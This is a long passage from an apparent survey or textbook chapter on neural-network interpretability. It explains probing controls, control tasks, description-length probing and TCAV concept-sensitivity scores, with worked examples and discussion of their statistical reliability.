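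In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied a related control to BERT, a language model whose activations for a word depend on the surrounding words. They compared these activations with representations that identified only the word. BERT's activations provided more information about parts of speech than the word-only representations in just five of eleven languages. A probe could therefore distinguish nouns from verbs very accurately without showing that BERT had derived any information from context.

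Probing an untrained network, with the same layers as the trained one but random weights, tests how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the input and the architecture. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that probes can be very accurate on untrained language models unless testers sharply reduce the probe's training data, and gives this as a reason to doubt what high accuracy means. This control matters most when the concept can almost be read off the input. Crabbé and van der Schaar probed a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer and recovered patients' cancer grades with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy, but doctors calculate the grade from two scores that the network received as inputs. An untrained network might well have preserved the grade too, so the accuracy alone doesn't show that the network learned it through training.

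The difference in accuracy between a probe and its control also has to be larger than chance would be likely to produce. Suppose a probe on the untrained network gets 30 of the same 40 images right, against 34 for the trained one. The two probes disagree on ten images, and the trained network's probe is right on seven of them. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur 34 per cent of the time, so those 40 images would not show that training made the concept easier to read.

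### Control tasks

A flexible probe may learn a task largely by itself, using the activations only to tell one input from another. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving probes a second task with meaningless labels. In the real task, probes predicted each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could get the tags right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The paper's measure, selectivity, is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

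| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large one is much better at memorising. Its extra tenth of a point in accuracy may therefore come from the probe rather than from ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer, training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights could all make probes more selective. Dropout, the most popular way of regularising probes at the time, did not consistently make them more selective.

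Control tasks need inputs that recur, but photographs seldom do. If every image is new, a probe cannot learn to predict random labels, and the control becomes the same as shuffling the labels. A tester could instead give random labels to kinds of object, so that all zebras and teapots count as "yes" and all tigers and shirts as "no", and then test the probe on new pictures of the same kinds of object. A high score would mean that the probe can memorise a list of objects. A "striped" probe trained on only a few kinds of striped object might also have memorised those objects instead of learning to detect stripes.

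A high score on the control task can reflect what the network encodes as well as what the probe can memorise, because the random tag depends on the word and the activations encode the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) exposed this weakness with a probe that adapts a language model through its prompt. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it look the least selective of the probes compared, but another experiment in the paper suggested otherwise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy.

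### Description length

Another approach measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has to send all the labels to Bob, who has only the activations. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a confident, correct probe makes the message short. The method also counts the bits Bob needs to obtain the probe.

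*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the two standard ways to measure description length. The variational code includes the bits needed to specify the probe's weights to the required precision. In the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sender and receiver retrain the same probe after each block.

Suppose there are 80 yes-or-no labels, in blocks of 10, 10, 20 and 40. Each label in the first block takes 1 bit to encode because there is no probe yet. The table shows two cases, assuming for simplicity that a probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

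| Block | Concept easy to read: probability | Cost in bits | Concept hard to read: probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| Next 10 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| Next 20 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| Last 40 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Total | | 19.2 | | 37.7 |

Both probes do equally well on the last block, but the total shows that one concept needed far fewer examples.

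Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe. On the layer of ELMo that represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), but the online code needed 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. Accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten probe designs tested, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

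The advantage is smaller when Voita and Titov compare ELMo with an untrained version, which kept the trained word representations but had random weights above them. For parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8 per cent with the trained network and 95.7 per cent with the untrained one, and the variational code needed 209,000 and 273,000 bits respectively. The error rate is almost twice as high with the untrained network, although Voita and Titov treat such accuracies as too close to be informative. The variational and online codes can also rank the two networks differently. For deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code for ELMo's second layer was slightly shorter with the untrained network, while the online code was clearly shorter with the trained one. Description length is a useful addition to accuracy, especially in its online form, which needs only an ordinary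 probe and several rounds of training.

### Whether a probe should be simple

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the opposite rule, which is to use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a property T and the activations R:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's cross-entropy, its average loss in bits per label on new data, can be lower than H(T|R) only by chance in the sample. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a minimum for the information the activations hold about the property, and a better probe gives a higher minimum. If half the images are striped, H(T) is 1 bit, and a linear probe with a cross-entropy of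 0.6 shows that the activations hold at least 0.4 bits about stripes. If a larger probe reaches 0.3, they hold at least 0.7 bits, and the linear probe's figure was an underestimate. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the property.

The mathematics is sound, but it measures how much information a layer holds about the image, which can't be more than the pixels hold. Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's activations likewise contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. They therefore call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Their follow-up, *Pareto Probing* (2020), weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

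Pimentel and colleagues' control is also closer to Hewitt and Liang's than the dispute suggests. Hewitt and Liang randomise the labels, while Pimentel and colleagues change the representation. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found, in theory and experiments, that the two kinds of control are equivalent provided both are random.

The right probe depends on the claim being tested. A simple linear probe gives better evidence that a layer presents stripes in a readable form, because it can compute less on its own. It is also the only kind that supplies a CAV. Showing that a layer lacks information about stripes, for example after someone has tried to remove it, requires the strongest probe available, since a linear probe can miss a concept that a probe with a curved boundary finds. In both cases the control should use the same type of probe, with the same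 settings and the same amount of data. Pimentel and colleagues are right that a weak probe's failure proves little, but their rule would make "encoded" almost meaningless for a network that preserves its input.

### Comparing layers

Kim and colleagues trained probes at each layer of an image classifier. The probes detected colours with high accuracy throughout the network, but detected more abstract concepts, such as objects and people, more accurately in the later layers. This fits earlier findings that early layers detect edges and other simple features, which later layers combine. Low accuracy at an early layer does not prove that the layer doesn't represent an object, because a better probe might detect it there.

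Schmalwasser and colleagues tracked how readable textures were in a ResNet50 during training by computing CAVs after every pass through the training images. The probes became more accurate as the network did, and both improved suddenly when the researchers cut the learning rate. Textures were more likely to be readable in early and middle layers than in late ones. "Wave" was the easiest texture to read in the first of the network's four blocks but only the 32nd easiest in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. A tester who probed only the last block could wrongly conclude that the network had never represented waves.

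Small differences in probe accuracy between layers deserve little weight. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself. Voita and Titov found that, with a larger probe, changing the random starting point alone could reverse which of the two layers gave higher accuracy.

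### Looking at the images

Sorting other images by their cosine similarity to the CAV sometimes reveals a shortcut that the training and test images share, which held-out accuracy can't detect. This happened with the "CEO" vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of neckties by a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties.

Another check starts with a random image and repeatedly changes its pixels to move the activations further in the CAV's direction. For "knitted texture", "corgis" and "Siberian huskies", this produced patterns that Kim and colleagues recognised as the intended concepts. Both checks rely on human judgement, and people can easily see stripes in a picture when they are looking for them. Sorting is more convincing if the pictures include some that the CAV might confuse with the concept, such as plain animals on grass, and if the person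 judging them doesn't know which vector produced the order.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether its network nevertheless represented concepts that human players use. They trained probes to predict the values of these concepts from the network's activations, and many of the predictions were accurate.

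A chess position already determines the values of many concepts, so an accurate probe doesn't by itself show that the network learned them. Repeating the probes during training gives stronger evidence. Early versions of AlphaZero's network have the same architecture and receive the same positions as input, so they serve much like an untrained control. Many concepts became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. This timing suggests that learning to play well made the concepts easier to read from the network, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero used them to choose its moves.

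This kind of probing can find only concepts that people already have labels for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched for new concepts in AlphaZero without labels, and used versions of the network from different stages of training to select complex positions. It then tested whether people could understand and apply the concepts by giving four of the world's top grandmasters example positions for each one to study.

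## Measuring how a prediction responds to a concept

An accurate probe shows that a layer encodes stripes, but the zebra score may not depend on them. Kim and colleagues test this by measuring the conceptual sensitivity, which is how fast the score would change if the activations moved along the CAV while the network's weights stayed fixed.

Let a be the activations of one image at the chosen layer, h(a) the class score that the later layers compute from them, and v the CAV, scaled to length 1. A step of size ε along the CAV changes the score by h(a + εv) − h(a). The sensitivity S is the limit of this change divided by ε as ε shrinks to zero.

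The gradient g, with entries g₁, g₂ and so on, gives a quick way to calculate it. The step raises the first activation by εv₁, which adds about εg₁v₁ to the score. It raises the second by εv₂, which adds about εg₂v₂, and so on through the layer. Adding up these contributions and dividing by ε gives

S = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … = g · v.

The result is exact in the limit if h is smooth at a. The tester needs to compute g only once for each image, class and layer, and can then multiply it by the CAV of any concept. The sensitivity is positive when the angle between g and v is less than 90 degrees.

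### From one image to a class

The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which S > 0. Suppose the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and four zebra photographs have the gradients below.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.12 + 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 4 | (0.04, −0.031) | 0.024 − 0.0248 | −0.0008 |

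Two of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. For the first photograph, a step of 0.01 along the CAV would raise the zebra score by about 0.006.

A TCAV score of 1 means a small enough step in the concept's direction would raise the class score of every image in the class. A score of 0.5 means it would do so for half of them. In that case, the concept may have no consistent effect, or it may strongly raise the class score for some images and strongly lower it for others.

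A score of 0 means that the step would not raise the class score of any image. Wenkmann and Garreau interpret a low score as a strong negative effect, but a network that ignores the concept can also score 0, because a sensitivity of zero doesn't count as positive. In the toy network, where the gradient is always (4, 0), the CAV (0, 1) gives a sensitivity of 0 for every image, so the TCAV score is 0.

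A trained CAV will rarely be that exact. If a different sample of examples tilted it to (0.01, 1), every sensitivity would be 0.04 and the TCAV score would rise to 1. A tilt to (−0.01, 1) would return the score to 0.

The same thing can happen in real networks. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, applied TCAV to the last layers of two kinds of image network, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0. After these layers, the networks only average the activations over the image and apply a linear classifier, so the gradient is the same for every image. Every TCAV score at these layers was therefore exactly 0 or 1, depending only on the angle between the CAV and the classifier's weights.

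### What counting signs loses

In the worked example, the sensitivity of −0.0008 counts as much as the sensitivity of 0.6. Turning the CAV by one degree, to about (0.614, 0.789), makes the fourth sensitivity slightly positive and raises the TCAV score from 0.5 to 0.75, although the network's response has hardly changed. Schnoor and colleagues criticise the score for ignoring magnitudes and for jumping when a sensitivity crosses zero. This jump is one reason the score varies between runs.

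In the Cambridge dissertation *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Martin (2019) found that CAVs for "dotted" and "striped" gave the same TCAV score for zebras in the last block of the image network Inception v3. Images of pure noise also got the same score for "striped" as zebras did, although the sensitivities were very different. Counting only sensitivities above 0.05 filtered out nearly all the noise without losing any of the zebras.

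Martin suggests training random CAVs, each to separate two sets of random images, and setting this threshold at the mean of their sensitivities plus two standard deviations. With a threshold of 0.05, the score in the worked example would be 0.5 both before and after the CAV turned.

Other measures use the size of the sensitivities, an option that Kim and colleagues mention. The software library Captum reports two scores, described in its *Concept-based Interpretability*. One is the usual count of signs, and the other divides the sum of the positive sensitivities by the sum of the absolute values of all the sensitivities. In the example, the second score is 0.96 ÷ 1.1608, or about 0.83, because the two positive sensitivities are much larger than the negative ones. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for measuring how concepts affect language models, uses the sensitivity itself, compressed to lie between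 −1 and 1.

Raw magnitudes depend on the scale of the network's outputs. Doubling every class score would double every sensitivity without changing any prediction, so raw values are hard to compare between networks. Counting signs avoids the scale problem but can make a very weak response look strong. Rahman and colleagues trained one classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, so it had no real diagnosis to learn. Its outputs varied far less between images than those of the real melanoma classifiers, yet its largest TCAV effect was 83 per cent of the median for the real classifiers.

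### Testing the score against chance

Even two random sets of images yield a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train the concept's CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different set of random images, and calculate a TCAV score for each CAV. If the concept is meaningful, the scores should be consistent.

They check this with a two-sided t-test, in which the null hypothesis is that the average score is 0.5. With n scores that have a mean m and a standard deviation s, the test statistic is

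t = (m − 0.5) ÷ (s/√n).

They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They have two hypotheses, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras, but the test filtered it out. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

A small effect can pass the test. Suppose the 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then t is about 4.5, which chance would produce roughly once in 100,000 tests, even though the concept raises the class score for barely more than half the images. The test also can't detect a flaw in the positive examples, such as grass behind most of the striped things, because every run uses the same examples.

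The published software uses a slightly different test. Its plotting function, `plot_results()`, compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs instead of with 0.5, and doesn't apply the Bonferroni correction. It draws any concept that fails the test as a bar of height 0.01 with an asterisk, which a reader could mistake for a TCAV score near zero.

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), Pfau, Young and colleagues tested how often TCAV's t-test gives false positives. They chose pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, such as textures for the class "great white shark" and colours for "apron". The t-test found all of them significant, even after correction. They argue that the test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary.

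Martin's measurements for zebras support this. The scores of random CAVs averaged between 0.51 and 0.61 in the five layers he tested, but their standard deviation grew from 0.07 in the earliest to 0.50 in the last, so most of the ten random vectors in the last layer must have scored close to 0 or 1.

Pfau and colleagues use a permutation test instead. Like the control for probe accuracy, it shuffles the labels, but it calculates a score for each of up to 500 vectors obtained from shuffled labels. The p-value is the share of these vectors whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's score. If 30 of 500 vectors have scores that far from 0.5, the p-value is 0.06.

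With this test and Pfau and colleagues' own sensitivity measure, 5 per cent of the colour pairs and 13 per cent of the texture pairs were significant before correction, and none were afterwards. The comparison assumes that texture doesn't affect the network's predictions for sharks and that colour doesn't affect its predictions for aprons, which nobody had established independently. Still, the permutation test is more useful than the t-test because it checks whether a meaningless vector could easily have scored as high. In a layer where every vector scores 0 or 1, no concept could pass the permutation test, but one that scored 1 in nearly every run would easily pass the t-test.

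### Networks with a known answer

Many of Kim and colleagues' results on GoogLeNet and Inception v3 matched common sense. For example, "red" was relevant to the class "fire engine", and "Siberian husky" was relevant to "dogsled". Other results suggested bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and a concept for one race was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball", although the networks' labels included neither gender nor race. Results for texture concepts appeared in earlier layers, while the effect of race grew stronger towards the output.

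These findings are plausible, but nobody knew in advance what the networks relied on, so Kim and colleagues built a test in which the answer was approximately known. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each. With no noise, the caption always named the class, such as "cab". At a noise level of 0.3, each picture had a 30 per cent chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead. They trained four networks, each on pictures with a different noise level.

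A network could learn to classify these pictures from the object, the caption or both. To estimate which it had used, Kim and colleagues measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. High accuracy suggested that it relied on the object rather than the caption. For each class, they then trained one CAV on the pictures and another on the captions, with the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

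For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable.

This is useful evidence that TCAV scores can follow a change in what a network has learned, but it covers only four networks and two concepts that are easy to tell apart. The approximate answer is also incomplete. Accuracy without captions shows that the object is enough for a correct answer, but a network might still give the caption equal weight when both are present. Suppose a cab adds 3 to the cab score, the word "cab" adds another 3, and the network needs a total of 2 to answer "cab". The network would be right every time without captions, even though half the score on captioned pictures came from the word.

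Rahman and colleagues ran a harder test using concepts that often occur together. They trained 16 control classifiers, each to detect one clinical feature, such as pigmentation or visible blood vessels. For each feature, they paired training images that differed in that feature but were similar in six others. TCAV passed if, in at least six of eight settings, the trained feature had the highest average score and that score differed significantly from the scores of random CAVs.

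TCAV passed for 11 of the 16 controls. It failed for all four built on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and for one of the pigmentation controls built on ResNet-50. A different method, which generates images with more or less of a feature and records how the classifier's output changes, passed for all 16. Rahman and colleagues note that they knew what each control was trained to detect but not how it did so, and that some may have used other features that accompany the target. They also attribute part of TCAV's weak result to the layers they tested, where scores could only be 0 or 1.

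### What people saw in saliency maps

Kim and colleagues also used the captioned pictures to test whether people could tell from saliency maps what a network relied on. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. The study covered two kinds of saliency map and two of the four networks, one trained with fully reliable captions and the other with fully random ones.

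Each person worked with one network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task they saw four pictures with their saliency maps, rated the importance of the image and of the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

People could tell from the maps which concept was more important only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or picked the wrong one. They were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

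The study is good evidence that people couldn't use these maps to compare an object with a caption. But it doesn't show that they would have done better with TCAV, because none of them saw a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues compared the TCAV scores with the approximate answer themselves. They nevertheless say on their software page, without citing a test, that people with little knowledge of machine learning can understand the explanations.

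A fair comparison would give a second group the TCAV scores and ask the same questions. They would probably do well, since they would only have to pick the larger of two numbers. It would be more informative to ask them what a score means, such as whether 0.9 for "striped" implies that a zebra without stripes would lose its label.

### Grading diabetic eye disease

Kim and colleagues' medical example was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors assign them by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment.

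For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the relevant signs and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, microaneurysms scored highly, as expected, but so did a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The network also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A medical specialist who discussed this with the researchers said she would like the network to give that type of aneurysm less weight for grade 1.

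The high score gave the specialist a specific and plausible explanation for a known error. The experiment did not confirm this explanation, which would require reducing the network's response to the sign and checking whether the errors became less frequent. The experiment also recorded only one specialist's response.

Storås and Sundgaard (2024) ran a similar analysis on public data in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*. They trained CAVs for six signs, using 45 positive examples of each and 20 different sets of 45 negatives. They balanced the other signs between positives and negatives, then calculated TCAV scores on 50 images of each grade.

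The results largely agreed with medical guidelines. Microaneurysms ranked highest for grade 1, and newly formed blood vessels for grade 4, the only grade in which they occur. The exception was grade 2, where the highest-ranked sign was an abnormality of small vessels that doctors mainly associate with grade 3. Storås and Sundgaard found that several of the grade 2 images contained this sign, and that the network had graded several grade 3 images as grade 2. They therefore consider the network's sensitivity to the sign reasonable, and say the next step is to get feedback from eye doctors.

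In both studies, a sign of a more severe grade had an unexpectedly high TCAV score. Kim and colleagues treated this as a clue to an error in the network, while Storås and Sundgaard thought it partly reflected the images. Either explanation could be right, and the TCAV score alone isn't enough to tell which. Agreement with the guidelines is also weaker evidence than it seems, because signs of the disease tend to occur together, so the CAV for one sign may partly capture others.

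### What a small push leaves open

The derivative in TCAV measures how the score would change if the image had slightly more of a concept, not how much the concept contributed to the score. Kim and colleagues' software page, however, presents TCAV as a way to understand what signals a network uses for prediction.

Suppose a network computes its zebra score as 4 × stripes − 2 until the stripes activation reaches 1, after which more stripes make no difference. A zebra photograph with a stripes activation of 3 scores 2. Raising the activation to 3.01 doesn't change the score, so the sensitivity is 0, but setting it to 0 would lower the score to −2 and remove the zebra label. If every zebra photograph were like this, the TCAV score for "striped" would be 0, although the label depended entirely on stripes. Erasing the concept from the activations is therefore a stronger test.

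The opposite error is a high TCAV score for a concept that contributed nothing to the predictions. Suppose another network's zebra score is 4 × grass + stripes − 2, and the zebras are so far away that the stripes activation is 0 in every photograph. The grass activation is 1 in each, so each zebra score is 2. The sensitivity to stripes is still 1 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1, even though stripes added nothing to the zebra scores.

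Some versions of TCAV replace the gradient at a single point with another measure. Captum's tutorial *TCAV Image* uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the image's activations. In the first network, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 4 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is about 1.3, so this version does detect the effect of stripes.

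By default, Captum uses yet another measure, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding activation. This can change the sign of the sensitivity. In the worked example, the second photograph had a gradient of (−1, 0.5) and a sensitivity of −0.2. If its activations were (0.5, 2), the product would be (−0.5, 1) and the sensitivity would be +0.5. Two studies that report "TCAV scores" may therefore have measured different quantities.

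Pfau and colleagues take a larger step along the CAV and record the change in the output. To compare this method with the derivative, they raised the contrast of the cancerous images in a set of lymph node tissue images, so that contrast became a clue, and trained a network to detect cancer in them. They then changed the contrast of each image by 3 per cent, which is hardly visible, and checked whether each method predicted which images' outputs would change most.

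Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was −0.09 for the derivative and 0.85 for a step of length 10. TCAV was designed to describe classes, so ranking individual images is a demanding test. But errors in the derivatives also affect the class score computed from them, and here the derivatives were no better than chance at predicting the effect of a real change to the image.

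A longer step can also take the activations far from those of any real image. When Martin pushed activations a long way along the "striped" CAV, the probability of "zebra" approached 1 for photographs of horses and even of the sky. A similar push along the "sky" CAV made the network label every image "ear" (of corn).

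## Making the score reproducible across samples and layers

Two testers with the same network, zebra photographs and striped examples can still get different TCAV scores, because each draws their own random negatives. In the earlier example of four zebra photographs, turning the CAV (0.6, 0.8) slightly raised the score from 0.5 to 0.75, and new negatives can have the same effect. Suppose this CAV is the mean of the positives, (0.9, 1.2), minus the mean of the negatives, (0.3, 0.4). If a second tester's negatives average (0.28, 0.415), the CAV becomes (0.62, 0.785). The fourth photograph, whose gradient is (0.04, −0.031), then has a sensitivity of 0.0005 instead of −0.0008, so it counts as positive.

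### Why more negatives may not steady the score

Wenkmann and Garreau measure a CAV's variability by adding up the variances of its entries over repeated draws of negative examples. For a difference of means with fixed positives, only the average of the negatives varies, so this total is a single negative's total variance divided by N, the number of negatives. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the total also falls as 1/N for logistic regression and SVMs when N is large. An image's sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance falls as 1/N too.

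The TCAV score, however, keeps only the sign of each sensitivity. When the number of negatives, N, is large, the sensitivity of one image roughly follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√N. The probability that it is positive is Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If μ is 0.1 and σ is 1, this probability rises from 62 per cent with 10 negatives to 96 per cent with 300. If μ is 0, the probability is 50 per cent for any N.

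Wenkmann and Garreau call images with sensitivities at or near zero borderline points. Their sensitivities can change sign together because they all depend on the same CAV. If a quarter of the zebra photographs have μ = 0 and their signs always flip together, the score has a standard deviation of 0.125 at any N. If an image has a small but non-zero μ, its sign eventually settles as N grows, but this can take an impractical number of examples. With μ = 0.01 and σ = 1, a tester would need about 40,000 negatives to get the right sign 98 per cent of the time.

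To test this, they trained 50 CAVs at each sample size, from 10 to 300 random examples, and repeated the procedure ten times. The data included photographs, census records and film reviews. In most settings, adding random examples reduced the variance of the CAV but left the variance of the TCAV score roughly constant.

The size of the effect depended on the method used to compute the CAV. The table shows values calculated from the curves fitted for striped, zigzagged and dotted textures in one layer of ResNet-50. If the score's variance fell as 1/N, its standard deviation would drop from about 0.07 to 0.013.

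| Method | Fall in CAV variance from 10 to 300 negatives | Standard deviation of score, 10 negatives | Standard deviation of score, 300 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 95% | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| Logistic regression | 86% | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| SVM | 37% | 0.069 | 0.056 |

Borderline images may therefore explain only part of the instability. The SVM's score stayed unstable partly because its CAV did, and replacing the SVM with a difference of means would remove much of the variation. The problem was worse in some other settings. For the concept "male" in the census data, the SVM's fitted curve levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.31, which is enough to turn a high score into a low one.

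Adding positive examples also made the CAVs and sensitivities steadier, but its effect on the score was less predictable.

### Averaging several CAVs

Kim and colleagues addressed this by training many CAVs and averaging their scores, a procedure now known as Multi-TCAV. The average of s independent scores has 1/s of the variance of one score. When Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random examples into more and more subsets, the variance of the average fell as expected. They recommend averaging several runs of modest size to get a stable score, but using a single large sample to get a stable CAV.

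In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues point out that dividing N examples into s batches leaves each CAV with only N/s examples. Its sensitivities then have √s times the standard deviation they would have with all N examples, which moves the expected score towards 0.5.

Their formulas also show that splitting can increase the variance. For an image with √N μ/σ = 2, a single CAV trained on all the examples gives a positive sign 98 per cent of the time, and the variance of that vote is 0.022. With four batches, each CAV gives a positive sign only 84 per cent of the time, and the average of the four votes has a variance of 0.033. If μ is 0, splitting cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.0625. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice therefore makes most sense when many images are borderline, with μ near 0.

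They also split only the random examples and reuse the positives in every batch. A typical concept in Broden has about 50 positives, so splitting them as well would leave only ten for each of five batches.

### Replacing the sign with a smooth vote

α-TCAV uses all the examples to train one CAV, but replaces each image's yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1. For image i, the tester divides the sensitivity Sᵢ by its standard error τᵢ, which measures how much Sᵢ would vary if the tester drew new examples. The class score over m images is

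(1/m) × Σ Φ(κSᵢ/τᵢ),

where κ controls how sharply the vote changes around zero. A sensitivity of exactly zero gives a vote of 0.5, and one many standard errors from zero gives a vote close to 0 or 1.

When the concept vector is a difference of means, calculating τᵢ requires no further training. The tester calculates g · a for every positive and negative example, where g is the image's gradient. τᵢ² is the variance of these numbers among the positives, divided by the number of positives, plus the same quantity for the negatives. Each image needs its own τᵢ because each has its own gradient. The spread of sensitivities across the zebra photographs can't replace τᵢ because that spread includes real differences between photographs.

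Schnoor and colleagues propose two values of κ:

- With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, given the measured one and no prior expectation about it. "True" here means the sensitivity along the CAV that unlimited examples would produce.
- With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the expected score is the same as that of Multi-TCAV with s batches.

The second choice works because CAVs trained on separate batches would scatter by a predictable amount around the CAV trained on all the examples. The formula gives the probability that a batch would vote "positive", so the tester doesn't need to train a CAV on each batch and count the votes.

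Suppose the two entries of the CAV vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The votes of the first three zebra photographs are still almost exactly 1, 0 and 1. With κ = 1, the fourth photograph's vote is 0.21 with the first tester's CAV and 0.68 with the second's.

| Score | CAV (0.6, 0.8) | CAV (0.62, 0.785) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
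| α-TCAV matched to five batches, κ = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Under the paper's assumptions, the matched version never has a higher variance than Multi-TCAV. When μ is 0, its variance for a single image is 33 per cent lower with two batches and about 36 per cent lower with many batches. Schnoor and colleagues therefore advise testers to use all their examples for one CAV.

α-TCAV reduces the problem of borderline images but doesn't remove it. If μ is 0 and κ is 1, the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the sample size. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for an ordinary vote, and more examples don't lower it. The score also doesn't measure the strength of an effect. Dividing by τ shows how certain the sign is, so with enough examples even a tiny positive sensitivity gets a vote close to 1.

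The theory assumes that each image's sensitivity follows a normal distribution with a known variance. Wenkmann and Garreau's results support the normal distribution for large samples. In practice, however, the tester has to estimate the variance, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. With 30 positives, the estimate of their standard deviation would typically be off by about 13 per cent even if the data were normal.

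Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, using a frozen ResNet-18 with a small classifier trained on top. They covered ten attributes and ten bird classes. Each CAV used 40, 160 or 400 examples, and they drew new examples 250 times for each setting. The version matched to Multi-TCAV with five batches had the lowest variance and ordinary TCAV had the highest, but the ranking of the concepts hardly changed.

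They also compared the scores with two reference CAVs built from a separate, larger set of examples. One pooled all these examples. The other compared birds with and without an attribute within each species and averaged the results, so that the CAV for an attribute would be less likely to represent the species that usually have it. The two references sometimes gave very different shares of positive sensitivities. Against the within-species reference, the error of some smoothed scores rose slightly as the sample grew, because the larger sample estimated the pooled direction more precisely but didn't correct its entanglement with species.

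### Whether the original significance test survives

The result of Kim and colleagues' t-test depends on how many reruns the tester chooses. In the earlier example, an average score of 0.52 differed significantly from 0.5 after 500 reruns, with a test statistic of 4.5. After 20 reruns, the statistic would have been 0.9. Few average scores will be exactly 0.5, so with enough reruns almost any of them will differ significantly from it.

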